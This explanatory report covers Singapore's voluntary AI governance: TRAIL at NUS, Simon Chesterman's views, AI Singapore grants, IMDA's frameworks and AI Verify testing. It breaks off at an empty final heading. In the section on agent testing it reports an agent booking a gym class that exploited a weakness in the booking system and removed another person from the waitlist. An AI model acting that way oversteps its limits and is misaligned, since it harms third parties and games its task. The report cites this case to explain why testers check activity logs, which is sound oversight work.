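# NUS TRAIL, Simon Chesterman and Singapore's AI governance policy

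## Who does what: TRAIL, AI Singapore and the government agencies

Singapore has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Its government relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, rules for sectors such as finance and healthcare, and existing law. Scholars at TRAIL, the Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and the Law at the National University of Singapore (NUS), study this arrangement, as does Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the same university. Chesterman is also Senior Director of AI Governance at AI Singapore, a national programme that funds research and trains people. Like TRAIL, AI Singapore is not a regulator, although Chesterman's title may suggest that it is.

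### The agencies that make the policy

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, develops the frameworks and the tests. The oldest framework is the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI, which the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) first released in January 2019. Singapore's data protection act designates IMDA as the PDPC, according to a footnote in the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020).

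The minister for communications signed the foreword to the 2020 edition. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced the newest framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. IMDA worked on it with other government agencies and companies, and the current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA also works with member companies through the AI Verify Foundation to develop AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit dating from 2022.

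According to Remolina and Seah's *How to address the AI Governance discussion* (2019), a group of public bodies set up AI Singapore in May 2017 with up to S$150 million to build the country's AI capabilities. The founders included IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which distributes public research money. The foundation still supports the programme, and NUS hosts it.

### TRAIL since 2019

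TRAIL is newer than the policy it studies. It held its first seminar, on the automation of government decisions, in August 2019. Edwin Tong, then Senior Minister of State for Law and Health, officially launched it on 5 December that year at a privacy conference on the NUS law campus. According to the announcement from NUS (2019), Tong was confident that the centre could produce "valuable legal solutions and policies which benefit society". OpenGov Asia reported that he also encouraged researchers to work closely with the government on rules for new technology. The next day Yeong Zee Kin, then both an assistant chief executive of IMDA and deputy commissioner of PDPC, gave a keynote that covered the Model Framework. He also described how a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, had helped the government form its policies.

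This is weak evidence that TRAIL had a role in government policy. PDPC had released the first edition of the Model Framework more than ten months earlier and released the second about six weeks after Yeong's talk, so the new centre had little time to contribute. Ministers routinely offer good wishes at launches. In TRAIL's *Year in Review 2020* (2020), the founding director, Daniel Seng, described a mandate to inform debate on law and technology and to collaborate with research centres around the world, but mentioned no duty to advise the government.

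Seng ran TRAIL with two deputies, David Tan from the law faculty and Chang Ee-Chien from the School of Computing. NUS Law's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology*, an early brochure, also lists twelve academic fellows, including Chesterman, Ernest Lim and Tan Cheng Han, who was then at City University of Hong Kong. Lim, Tan Cheng Han and David Tan now co-direct the centre. They report in TRAIL's *Year in Review 2025* (2025) that Seng stepped down to direct the faculty's graduate programmes in intellectual property and technology law. Lim is a professor of private law and a vice dean of the faculty, according to *Ernest Lim*, a profile by the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre. Tan Cheng Han is also president of the Law Society of Singapore, the professional body for advocates and solicitors.

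The centre spends much of its time on intellectual property. Its main event of 2025 was a two-day conference on intellectual property and technology in August, with the head of the World Intellectual Property Organization as keynote speaker and more than 100 participants. Google, ByteDance and the law firm Baker McKenzie were the presenting sponsors. The Intellectual Property Office of Singapore was an institutional partner, and its training arm co-organised the yearly seminars on intellectual property law that TRAIL supports. TRAIL's best documented working ties with the state are with this office, which has no part in the Model Framework or AI Verify. The highlights on TRAIL's home page in late 2026 included a lecture on copyright in fashion, a careers talk for students and the launch of a book on economic torts.

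TRAIL and six partners, including Columbia, Oxford and Tsinghua, are holding an AI governance conference called *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence* on 10 and 11 December 2026. It will discuss how governance and liability rules can push AI to be more responsible and fairer. According to ServiceSetu's repost of the call for papers, Google is again the presenting sponsor. The 27 titles in TRAIL's *Accepted Papers* (2026) range from the right to a human decision to the liability of companies for AI agents, and none mentions the Model Framework, AI Verify or Singapore. Titles are a crude measure, but a centre that worked as an arm of Singapore's AI policy would presumably feature that policy more visibly in the programme.

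Readers of work by TRAIL, AI Singapore and IMDA should also know that Google has documented ties to all three and a direct interest in how Singapore regulates AI. The company sponsors TRAIL's conferences, has hosted a roundtable for AI Singapore and supplied a case study for IMDA's framework on agents. None of this shows that Google has shaped what any scholar wrote.

### Chesterman's posts and the AI Governance pillar

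TRAIL opened at NUS Law while Chesterman was dean of the faculty, a post he held from 2012 to 2022. He did not run the centre. Its early brochure lists him as an academic fellow but not as a member of the executive committee, and in 2025 the co-directors still counted a book he had co-edited among the work of their fellows. He is Senior Director of AI Governance at AI Singapore, according to GYSS's *Simon Chesterman*, a speaker biography on the site of the National Research Foundation's Global Young Scientists Summit, updated on 3 August 2026. He is also a vice provost of NUS and the founding dean of NUS College.

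Chesterman directs the AI Governance pillar at AI Singapore, but it is a little unclear where the pillar now sits. The NUS AI Institute also has a research group on governance and policy. Its page, *AI Governance and Policy*, lists Chesterman, the information systems professor Jungpil Hahn and two researchers as the team, and credits them with a series of roundtables on responsible AI. Another version of the institute's page has the same four people and nearly the same text, but credits AI Singapore with the roundtables. Most likely, one small group works under two names. Neither version announces a merger, and Chesterman's August 2026 biography still places his post at AI Singapore, so it is safer to say that the pillar and the institute share staff and a website than that the pillar has moved into the institute.

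The pillar works mainly by funding research. It held a grant round in 2021, and AI Singapore's *AI Governance Pillar Research Grant Call 2023* (2023) describes a later one, which had two themes. "Trustworthy AI" covered whether people should trust AI, including ways to reduce its risks through laws, markets, standards and other tools. "Trust in AI" covered perception and adoption, or whether people will trust it. A project with a single lead researcher could receive up to S$300,000, and one that crossed disciplines or institutions, or had several leads, up to S$800,000. Both limits included overheads, and funding could last at most three years. Lead researchers needed a full-time post at a university or research institute in Singapore, and companies could join only as collaborators. The pillar's scientific committee and AI Singapore assessed the proposals, with no stated role for IMDA.

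Within those themes, the call singled out three subjects: disinformation, ChatGPT in education, and the definition of fairness for AI governance testing. The third is directly relevant to AI Verify. A testing tool can compute whether a model for bank loans rejects one group of applicants more often than another, but it can't determine whether fairness requires equal rejection rates or equal error rates, which can conflict. The call included the questions of how to define fairness when the algorithmic measure differs from the public's sense of it, and how testing tools should handle values that people dispute or that change over time. Whoever builds a fairness test has to answer these questions, if only by default. AI Singapore expected the research to contribute "eventually" to frameworks, policies and technologies, but a funder's expectation is weak evidence that any result reached IMDA's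 software.

AI Singapore's newer *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) pairs the pillar with the organisation's technical research arm. It offered up to S$1.2 million per project, with at most S$900,000 for technical experts and S$300,000 for scholars from the humanities and social sciences. Applicants chose among discrimination, copyright, social resilience and the control of AI agents. IMDA's framework for agents also covers the last subject. But AI Singapore scheduled the projects to start on 1 January 2026 and IMDA published its revised text on 20 May, so the grants are very unlikely to have influenced that version, though they could inform a later one.

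The pillar also convenes people from industry, government and universities. NUS AI Institute's *AI Governance Roundtables* records five such meetings in Singapore between October 2023 and November 2024. The first, at AI Singapore, was about how to divide responsibility for an AI system between the company that develops it and the company that deploys it. The other four, at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Deloitte, covered transparency, sustainable growth, misinformation and the adoption of AI outside the technology sector. A parallel series was held in Bangkok, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Manila and, in October 2025, Vientiane. The organisers said they went abroad because American and European voices dominate discussion of responsible AI, and because much of that discussion never gets beyond general principles. They could be criticised for over-representing large companies, since four of the five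 Singapore meetings were held at such companies, although a venue is weak evidence of who spoke or what they said.

The NUS AI Institute publishes reports of these meetings on its site, alongside commentary by Chesterman, Hahn and others. According to the site, the pillar held its first research symposium in June 2023 as part of Asia Tech x Singapore, a large technology conference, and returned to the associated summit in May 2025.

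### How TRAIL, the pillar and the agencies connect

The strongest link is between TRAIL and AI Singapore's AI governance pillar, which have people in common. Hahn is deputy director of both, according to his biography for a symposium that AI Singapore held on human agency and AI. Chesterman, who moderated the symposium, is senior director of the pillar and a fellow of TRAIL. Hahn also publishes with the pillar's staff, including a paper with Hakim Norhashim that tries to measure how closely the values of language models match those of humans. Two people in overlapping posts will certainly talk to each other, but their job titles don't show whether the two institutions coordinate their research.

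Funding is a fairly weak link. NUS staff could apply to the 2023 call, so a TRAIL scholar with a full-time post there was eligible, and the 2025 theme of copyright is within the centre's expertise. But the published terms reserve nothing for TRAIL and give it no say in who wins funding.

Chesterman's documented contact with officials is mostly at conferences. In 2025 he appeared on a panel with Vanessa Wilfred, IMDA's deputy director for AI governance and safety, at *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event held by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore. The speakers' biographies show the division of labour. Wilfred leads the development of AI governance policy at IMDA, while Chesterman's biography lists university and AI Singapore posts, a journal, and many books and papers. Nanyang Technological University also put him on a programme with an assistant chief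 executive of IMDA and the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Such events let academics and officials hear each other's arguments, but they are poor evidence that either side changed its mind.

A formal role in writing the frameworks would be stronger evidence, but Chesterman's biographies list none. Those from the Young Scientists Summit and Concordia AI cover his posts in some detail but include no role in drafting the Model Framework and no seat in the AI Verify Foundation. PDPC describes the 2020 edition as its own proposal, made with advice from an Advisory Council and lessons from companies and from expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD. IMDA describes its framework for agents as joint work with agencies and leading companies. Individual academics may still have sent in comments during the first edition's six months of consultation, but any interested scholar can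 comment on a draft.

### The centre at Singapore Management University

Singapore gave a formal role in this policy to a centre at another university, Singapore Management University (SMU). In September 2018, more than a year before TRAIL opened, SMU's law school began a five-year research programme on the governance of AI and data, with S$4.5 million from the National Research Foundation and IMDA. That is more than five times the largest grant on offer in the pillar's 2023 call. Remolina and Seah, both research associates at the resulting Centre for AI and Data Governance, explain that its research was to support the Advisory Council on the ethical use of AI and data, an industry-led body that assists IMDA, and to inform discussion in government and industry.

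The second edition of PDPC's Model Framework leaves aside legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on society, and suggests exploring them through platforms such as the centre at SMU. Liability and intellectual property are among TRAIL's main subjects, and PDPC's deputy commissioner had spoken at TRAIL's launch the month before the text came out in January 2020, yet the SMU centre is the only example given. This may just reflect timing, because TRAIL was weeks old and IMDA was already funding the SMU centre. But it is consistent with the support each had at the time, when SMU had a government grant with a task attached and TRAIL had a minister's encouragement.

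The people involved are less divided than the institutions. In 2025, Chesterman and two co-editors brought out the second edition of *Law and Technology in Singapore*. One of the co-editors, Goh Yihan, directed the SMU centre in 2019 and was dean of SMU's law school.

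## Singapore's voluntary frameworks and tests, and the government's case for them

The Model Framework describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and AI Verify and later tools help the organisation check whether it does so. The law does not require companies to use any of them.

### The versions of the Model Framework

The 2019 and 2020 editions start from two principles: decisions that rely on AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. According to *AI Verify*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, companies apply these principles in four areas.

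One area is internal governance. A company should decide who answers for its AI systems, train those people and make sure that problems reach management. Another is human involvement in decisions. The company rates how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and gives a person more control as the two go up. A shop can let software recommend shoes without supervision, but a hospital should have a doctor approve a diagnosis. Operations management covers the data and the model, including where the data came from, whether it is biased and whether the company kept separate data for testing. The last area is communication. Companies should tell people how AI may affect them and give them a way to ask for a review.

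PDPC wrote these editions before ChatGPT existed. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation completed a version for generative AI in May 2024. *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the civil service journal Ethos, lists its nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (tracing where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. A single company can act on security or incident reporting, but alignment research and the public good look more like an agenda for governments and large developers.

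The version for AI agents, which MDDI announced on 22 January 2026, is more practical. Its four dimensions are:

- limiting risks in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data
- making humans accountable, by fixing the points at which a person must approve an action
- technical controls, such as testing the agent and letting it reach only approved services
- preparing users through openness and training.

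IMDA revised this text on 20 May. A client note by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes new material on risks from several agents working together and on how responsibility differs between platform providers and app developers. IMDA also added advice on automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well. It advises companies to monitor how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. For example, a reviewer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not checking them.

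### How an AI Verify test works

IMDA and PDPC released AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022, and its code has been public since June 2023. A company usually tests its own system on its own computers, so neither the model nor the data has to leave the company.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, a company starts by choosing a report template or laying out the pages itself, and that choice determines which tests and documents it needs. The framework covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth together with social and environmental well-being.

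Only explainability, robustness and fairness have technical tests in the standard templates. To run these tests, the company loads its model as a file, along with test data. The software feeds data into the model and examines the output, without looking at the model's internal workings.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report on a mock credit-risk model. The explainability test measures how much each input affects the model's predictions, and gender and race were among the eight inputs. The report suggested sharing these factors with stakeholders, or grouping them into broader categories if they were confidential. This advice didn't cover whether a lender should use race at all. The robustness test alters the data slightly and measures accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, and the report concluded that the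 model "may not be robust".

Process checks cover all 11 principles. Each describes a step that a careful developer would take, and the company answers yes, no or not applicable. The company must support each yes with documentary evidence, such as an internal policy. The fictional company in the sample report answered yes to 32 of 85 checks, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. For the missing steps, the report describes the risk and often leaves the company to decide whether it is acceptable. The Foundation updated the checks in May 2025 to cover generative AI, and the current *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106.

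The sample's summary page gives a score of 3 out of 3 for technical tests. This means that all three tests ran to the end, not that the model did well on them.

### A worked example: the loan model

In a hypothetical case, a bank tests a loan-approval model, which approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B.

The bank first has to choose a measure of fairness. According to the AI Verify Foundation's guide, there are more than 20, and no model can satisfy them all. The bank therefore answers three questions in the software: what it considers fair, whose treatment concerns it most, and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. If it answers the first with "equal representation", it would presumably get the two measures that compare approvals directly. These are equal selection parity, which is the difference (60 − 45 = 15), and disparate impact, which is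 the ratio (45 ÷ 60 = 0.75). The guide defines both by the number of approvals rather than the rate, which makes no difference here because the groups are the same size.

The report would give these figures with an explanation. Judging by the sample, the advice would then be that the bank need do nothing more if it considers the gap negligible and acceptable. Otherwise, it should look for bias in its data, review the model or correct the model's output afterwards.

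So the model would neither pass nor fail. The AI Verify Foundation (2023) stated in an early primer that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and has "no pass or fail", and the output format in its *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* has a field for each measure but none for a verdict. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA planned to add thresholds as the field matured, but the current framework's four elements are principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. American regulators, by contrast, have long used a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as a sign of possible discrimination, so 0.75 would be a warning.

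The choice of measure probably matters more than the missing pass mark. If the 60 and the 45 are exactly the applicants who would have repaid, the model approves every creditworthy applicant in both groups. A bank that chose true positive rate parity, which compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants only, could then report a gap of zero, and both reports would be accurate.

There is a decent argument for leaving this choice to the company, since a measure that suits loans may not suit medical screening, and the AI Governance pillar's 2023 grant call treated the definition of fairness as an open research question. But a customer who sees only the selected measure can't tell whether another would look worse. The toolkit can also print all the measures, and a sceptical customer should ask for that version.

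### Tools for language models and agents

The 2023 toolkit could not test language models. IMDA launched Project Moonshot in 2024 to test them. The AI Verify Foundation (2024) describes two kinds of test for applications that use language models: benchmarks for safety and capability, and automated red-teaming, in which software tries to provoke unwanted output. The results of both go into a standard report.

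In 2025, IMDA and the Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They concluded in their report that each company has to work out which risks matter for its own use, and that suitable test data rarely exists ready-made. Testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Language models could help grade the results, but only if used carefully.

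A starter kit for testing applications built on language models followed in January 2026, and another for agents on 14 October. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the second kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps in the testing: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

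The logs matter because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia told to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that only checked whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success.

On the same day, Ng announced the first five companies accredited by the Foundation as testers. AsiaOne notes that accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, so an accredited firm may not suit a given system. Accreditation is a step away from pure self-assessment, although companies do not have to hire a tester.

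### The government's reasons

In Ethos, officials argue that a country need not choose between innovation and safety, and that well-calibrated ways of managing risk give companies room to innovate responsibly. They also argue that nobody can anticipate every risk from a fast-moving technology, so a law that comes too early may be ineffective or hard to enforce. They haven't ruled out a general AI law and say they will keep assessing the need for one.

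Speed is an advantage of guidance. IMDA revised its framework for agents within four months of its launch, while the European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. The comparison makes Singapore look somewhat better than it should, since guidance is quick to change partly because it isn't binding.

Another reason for the voluntary approach is compatibility with foreign standards. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Singapore as expecting to follow global AI rules because it is too small to set them. The AI Verify Foundation has therefore mapped AI Verify onto other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) add in *Governing intelligence* that a small importer of technology can use voluntary guidance to avoid direct conflict with American, European and Chinese rules. A mapping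 can save a company from documenting the same practice twice, but it doesn't oblige European regulators to accept an AI Verify report as proof of compliance.

The government also argues that existing law covers many harms. Officials can order corrections to false news online whether or not AI produced it, and fair employment guidelines hold employers accountable for bias even when it comes from a model. Officials prefer to fill gaps they consider urgent with narrow laws.

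The clearest example is the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, which Parliament passed in October 2024. It bans online election advertising that realistically shows candidates saying or doing things they never said or did, whether made with AI or older editing tools. The ban applies only from the start of the formal election period until polls close, and authorities can order people and platforms to take the material down. At other times, the act doesn't cover deepfakes of politicians, though more general laws on falsehoods can still apply.

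### Which sector rules bind

Much of Singapore's AI policy for specific sectors is also guidance. The health ministry's guidelines on AI share good practice with developers and hospitals. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks and manage those risks from development to retirement. They should also manage the risks of AI they buy from others. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether more guidance is needed for AI agents.

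MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, and breaching them is not in itself an offence. But MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses an institution's risk, and a bank depends on MAS for its licence. A bank therefore has much more reason to follow the guidelines than a retailer has to follow the Model Framework.

AI in Singapore is also subject to some binding statutes. Allen and colleagues point to the Road Traffic Act and the Health Products Act, which address particular uses of AI, and to the Personal Data Protection Act, which governs how organisations in any sector collect, use and disclose personal data. Liability for losses caused by AI systems is a separate matter.

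### Uptake and effect

It is hard to say how many companies use these frameworks and tests, because the available figures mostly count companies that helped draft the framework for agents and October's starter kit. Those figures are evidence that large companies take an interest in what IMDA writes, but not that any company follows it. Use of AI Verify is also hard to count because a company can run the tests privately and never publish the report.

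About a year after the launch, the Future of Privacy Forum judged that AI Verify needed wider recognition and adoption to succeed, and that low cost would be critical. Making the code public reduced the cost, but companies still need staff to collect the documents for about a hundred checks.

The evidence that testing changes what companies do is even weaker. IMDA publishes case studies, but companies contribute them and have an incentive to choose their successes. The 2025 pilot produced useful information about how to test, but much less about what happened to the systems afterwards. No study seems to have recorded how often a test led a company to change, delay or drop a product, though such a record would be more convincing.

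Allen and colleagues call the arrangement "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences businesses through instruments without legal force. They work at SMU, and IMDA helped fund the university's earlier research on AI governance, so they are not complete outsiders. They think the approach may appeal to other countries, but that it is too early to tell whether it will succeed. They also doubt that it provides enough accountability as generative AI adds risks such as misinformation, and they suggest stronger measures.

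### Two objections

A problem with voluntary tests is that careful companies are the most likely to take them. A lender that suspects its model discriminates has a good reason not to run a fairness test, because the result would be written evidence against it.

The best defence of Singapore's voluntary approach is that the government can legislate quickly if companies behave badly, and companies know this. Allen and colleagues see this as an important difference from countries where new laws are slower and more contested. It could make voluntary guidance work better in Singapore than elsewhere. But the threat of legislation is only effective if officials can tell which companies ignore the guidance, and private self-tests give them little information about that.

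Another objection is that the tests can miss risks in the underlying models. Many companies build products on a language model from a foreign developer. They can test whether their chatbot gives bad advice, but they can't inspect how the developer trained the model, and they have no reason to check whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

The government's AI Safety Institute tests and evaluates models, and on 12 June 2026 Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways to test the most advanced ones. The agreement does not give the government the power to require such tests. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, links it to concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

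Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, has since conceded part of the point, arguing in CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) that malicious users can get around companies' safeguards by switching to openly available models. Someone who downloads a model to break into computers can also skip Singapore's voluntary tests, such as AI Verify. Four days later, on 6 October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing stronger protections. Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026) reports that Teo had already suggested in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, where the rules are compulsory.

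## Chesterman's case for law, and how far the government has moved

Chesterman wants somewhat more law on AI than Singapore has. He thinks existing law can deal with most uses of AI, and he would add new rules only where it falls short. His *From Ethics to Law* (2023), which draws on his book *We, the Robots?* (2021), sets out the argument.

### What AI principles add to existing law

Companies, governments and international bodies have published dozens of sets of AI principles since 2016. According to Chesterman, nearly all of those written since 2018 cover the same six themes: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. He told APIEx (2025), the organiser of a legal symposium, that he still held this view, although sustainability had since become more prominent.

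He then asks whether anyone needs these principles. Accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly require companies to obey laws that most countries already have. If the law bans racial discrimination in lending, a bank breaks it whether a clerk or a model discriminates. Safety is largely a matter of product liability and reasonable cybersecurity. Only human control and transparency might require restrictions beyond existing law. Chesterman therefore sees little point in another list of principles, and asks instead why, when and how governments should regulate AI.

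Chesterman counts the Model Framework among the "softer norms" that governments developed while they were slow to pass laws. He complains that the people who draft such documents spend much more effort on the principles than on what those principles mean in practice. That criticism is fair to many of the documents, but less so to Singapore's. Whatever the weaknesses of AI Verify, its hundred or so process checks are an attempt to turn principles into things a company can do.

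### Why regulate, and when

One reason to regulate is that markets fail. Buyers know less about an AI system than its maker does, and a system can injure people who never bought it, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car. Other rules protect rights, so the law can ban racial discrimination even where discriminating would be efficient. Chesterman also thinks that some public decisions should stay with humans however good the machines become. A court ruling is legitimate partly because the public can hold the judge to account, so a more accurate machine could not adequately replace the judge.

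But regulation can constrain innovation, burden companies unnecessarily and distort markets. Chesterman expects countries to weigh these drawbacks differently. He thinks the question is when to regulate a new technology, not whether to.

Regulation is hard to time because of the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge observed in 1980 that governments can control a technology in its early stages, but know too little about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow. Chesterman gives the example of cars. A British royal commission studied their risks in 1906 and worried mainly about dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to reduce them meet economic and political resistance.

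Collingridge advised keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible. Singapore's guidance is flexible, since IMDA can rewrite a framework in a few months. But rewriting it can't reverse a company's release of a dangerous model that anyone can download.

Chesterman considers two ways to act under this uncertainty. One is the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before taking precautions against an activity that could do serious harm. Critics object that a weak version is a truism and that a strong version defeats itself, because precautions can do harm too. Chesterman would apply the principle narrowly, to general AI (systems with broad human-level abilities), because both the nature and the probability of the danger are uncertain. The failure rate of self-driving cars may be unknown, but everyone understands what a crash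 is, so a government can compare the cars with human drivers.

In 2023 Chesterman thought general AI was far enough away that stopping well short of it would be excessive. He added that safeguards such as a kill switch should become mandatory if the path to general AI became clearer. The condition is sensible but vague, because he didn't specify what evidence would satisfy it or who would decide. In *When to Regulate AI*, a shorter version of the argument, he gave a reason for more urgency: the rush to deploy generative AI seemed to have made companies more willing to release potentially dangerous products.

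The alternative is "masterly inactivity", a term from nineteenth-century British policy on Afghanistan that means watchful restraint when the other options look worse. Chesterman notes that Britain's involvement there ended in humiliating defeat. He distinguishes a government that simply lets events play out from one that monitors a market, engages with its companies, and encourages industry standards and research on governance. Even the active kind has a drawback, because if the legislature does nothing, judges still make law, but only after something has gone wrong and only through the cases that reach them. He concludes that masterly inactivity "is not a strategy", though it may give a government time to develop one.

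Chesterman's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), also based on the book, gives a rough guide to when states should legislate. A state may prefer to wait until the country broadly agrees that a problem needs clear and firmly enforced rules. He thinks the legislature should then pass those rules, because a statute has the most legitimacy and works best at that point.

Chesterman doesn't apply the phrase to Singapore in either paper, but the country is a good example of the active kind. IMDA consults companies, builds tests and helps to fund research, and officials say they keep the need for a general law under review. On his argument, waiting is defensible as long as the government uses the time to work out which binding rules it wants, but it becomes harder to defend if it has no end point.

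### Red lines and enforcement

For most private uses of AI, from medical devices to smart homes, Chesterman would keep ordinary liability law with small changes. Companies might have to carry insurance and disclose when a system is AI, so that a victim can find the owner or manufacturer. Where the risks are hard to estimate, a regulator can let companies test products in a sandbox.

Chesterman wants red lines for a few uses, most obviously a ban on machines deciding to kill people. But if a machine has found the target and proposed the attack, a human who approves it may add very little, because people tend to accept the default. So he argues that the person in charge must know they will be accountable for the decision. IMDA's advice on reviewers who approve every request from an agent addresses a milder form of the same problem.

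He would also limit which decisions officials can hand over to AI. He thinks people should be able to challenge an unlawful public decision in court, and to challenge even a lawful one politically by identifying the official responsible. He calls New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, under which government agencies promise human oversight of high-impact algorithms, an important but insufficient step.

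Chesterman expects existing bodies, including data protection authorities, product safety agencies, financial regulators and courts, to handle most AI regulation. He also cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's suggestion that regulators of fast-changing industries issue "threats", informal requests for compliance backed by the possibility of binding rules. Singapore's guidance arguably works this way already, because its government can legislate quickly.

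The AI ombudsperson Chesterman proposes would help regulators find out which companies ignore such requests. In 2021 he described an office, independent of government and industry, that would investigate complaints, open its own inquiries and have access to relevant documents, including privileged ones. Its recommendations would not have to be binding, but the legislature should have to give reasons for rejecting them.

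An ombudsperson is probably Chesterman's most useful idea for Singapore, because one with a right to see documents could examine the AI Verify results that companies now keep private. The office would presumably need a statute, but a much narrower one than a general AI law.

### What he says about Singapore

Chesterman's remarks on Singapore are scattered. He praised it most clearly on a 2024 conference panel, saying that Singapore, as a small country, could not compete with China and the United States on scale and had sensibly invested in talent and in rules that encourage innovation. He described its dealings with industry as a partnership, in contrast to a more oppositional European approach.

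Chesterman's clearest criticism came in the interview with APIEx, where he said that Singapore "has erred on the side of under-regulation", except on matters such as national security and political stability. His examples of the exceptions were the laws on online falsehoods and election deepfakes. The criticism is fairly mild, because to err on the side of something can also mean to choose the safer mistake, and in the same answer he mentioned countries that now regret strict rules. The exceptions show that Singapore can pass binding rules on digital technology when it considers a problem serious, so its restraint elsewhere is a choice.

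Much of the rest is description. Chesterman's article for the online forum Just Security, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, calls soft norms or inaction a "rational approach for smaller jurisdictions", which have to take rules from others, but he doesn't name Singapore there. Anand, then a public affairs manager at the technology company Grab, called Singapore's approach "pro-innovation" in *AI and Robotics*, a summary of a 2023 webinar at which Chesterman spoke. Anand did not attribute the phrase to him, so it shouldn't count as Chesterman's praise.

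### An agency modelled on nuclear energy

A country that takes its rules from others has a strong interest in who writes them. In 2021 Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps states with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and in exchange they promise not to use it for weapons and accept checks. The AI agency would offer a similar exchange.

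Its remit would be narrow, because he thought that global regulation of AI in general was unrealistic and probably undesirable. He proposed red lines against:

- lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control
- systems that people might be unable to control or contain
- systems that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

For the last of these, a digital signature in the code could work like an aircraft's transponder. The agency would also develop safety standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate emergency responses. States would handle enforcement, as they do for the IAEA, which had about 2,500 staff and relied on the UN Security Council in extreme cases.

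Chesterman has always acknowledged the weaknesses of the comparison. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed, while AI is loosely defined and has very wide uses. Atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, but AI weapons may be neither. The founders of the IAEA had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI had produced no comparable disaster.

The Just Security article added a problem of incentives. Interest in restraining AI is weakest among the companies with the most leverage over it and strongest among the people with the least. International organisations make this worse because they are built for states and often resist giving companies a direct role. Chesterman saw two solutions, either including the companies in decision-making or breaking them up.

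Chesterman was gloomier still in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review essay. By then he had served as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, and he wrote that there was "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, didn't mention an agency. He also discussed the historian Waqar Zaidi's account of earlier campaigns to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Both campaigns failed, and civil aviation and nuclear power came under more modest oversight instead.

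The newest version of the proposal is also modest. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) appeared in the Straits Times on 6 July, during UN meetings on AI in Geneva. Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who was also involved in the UN advisory body. The agency they propose would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise, and give them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. They argue that voluntary commitments have a role but can't substitute for public authority.

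### Would powerful states and companies accept it?

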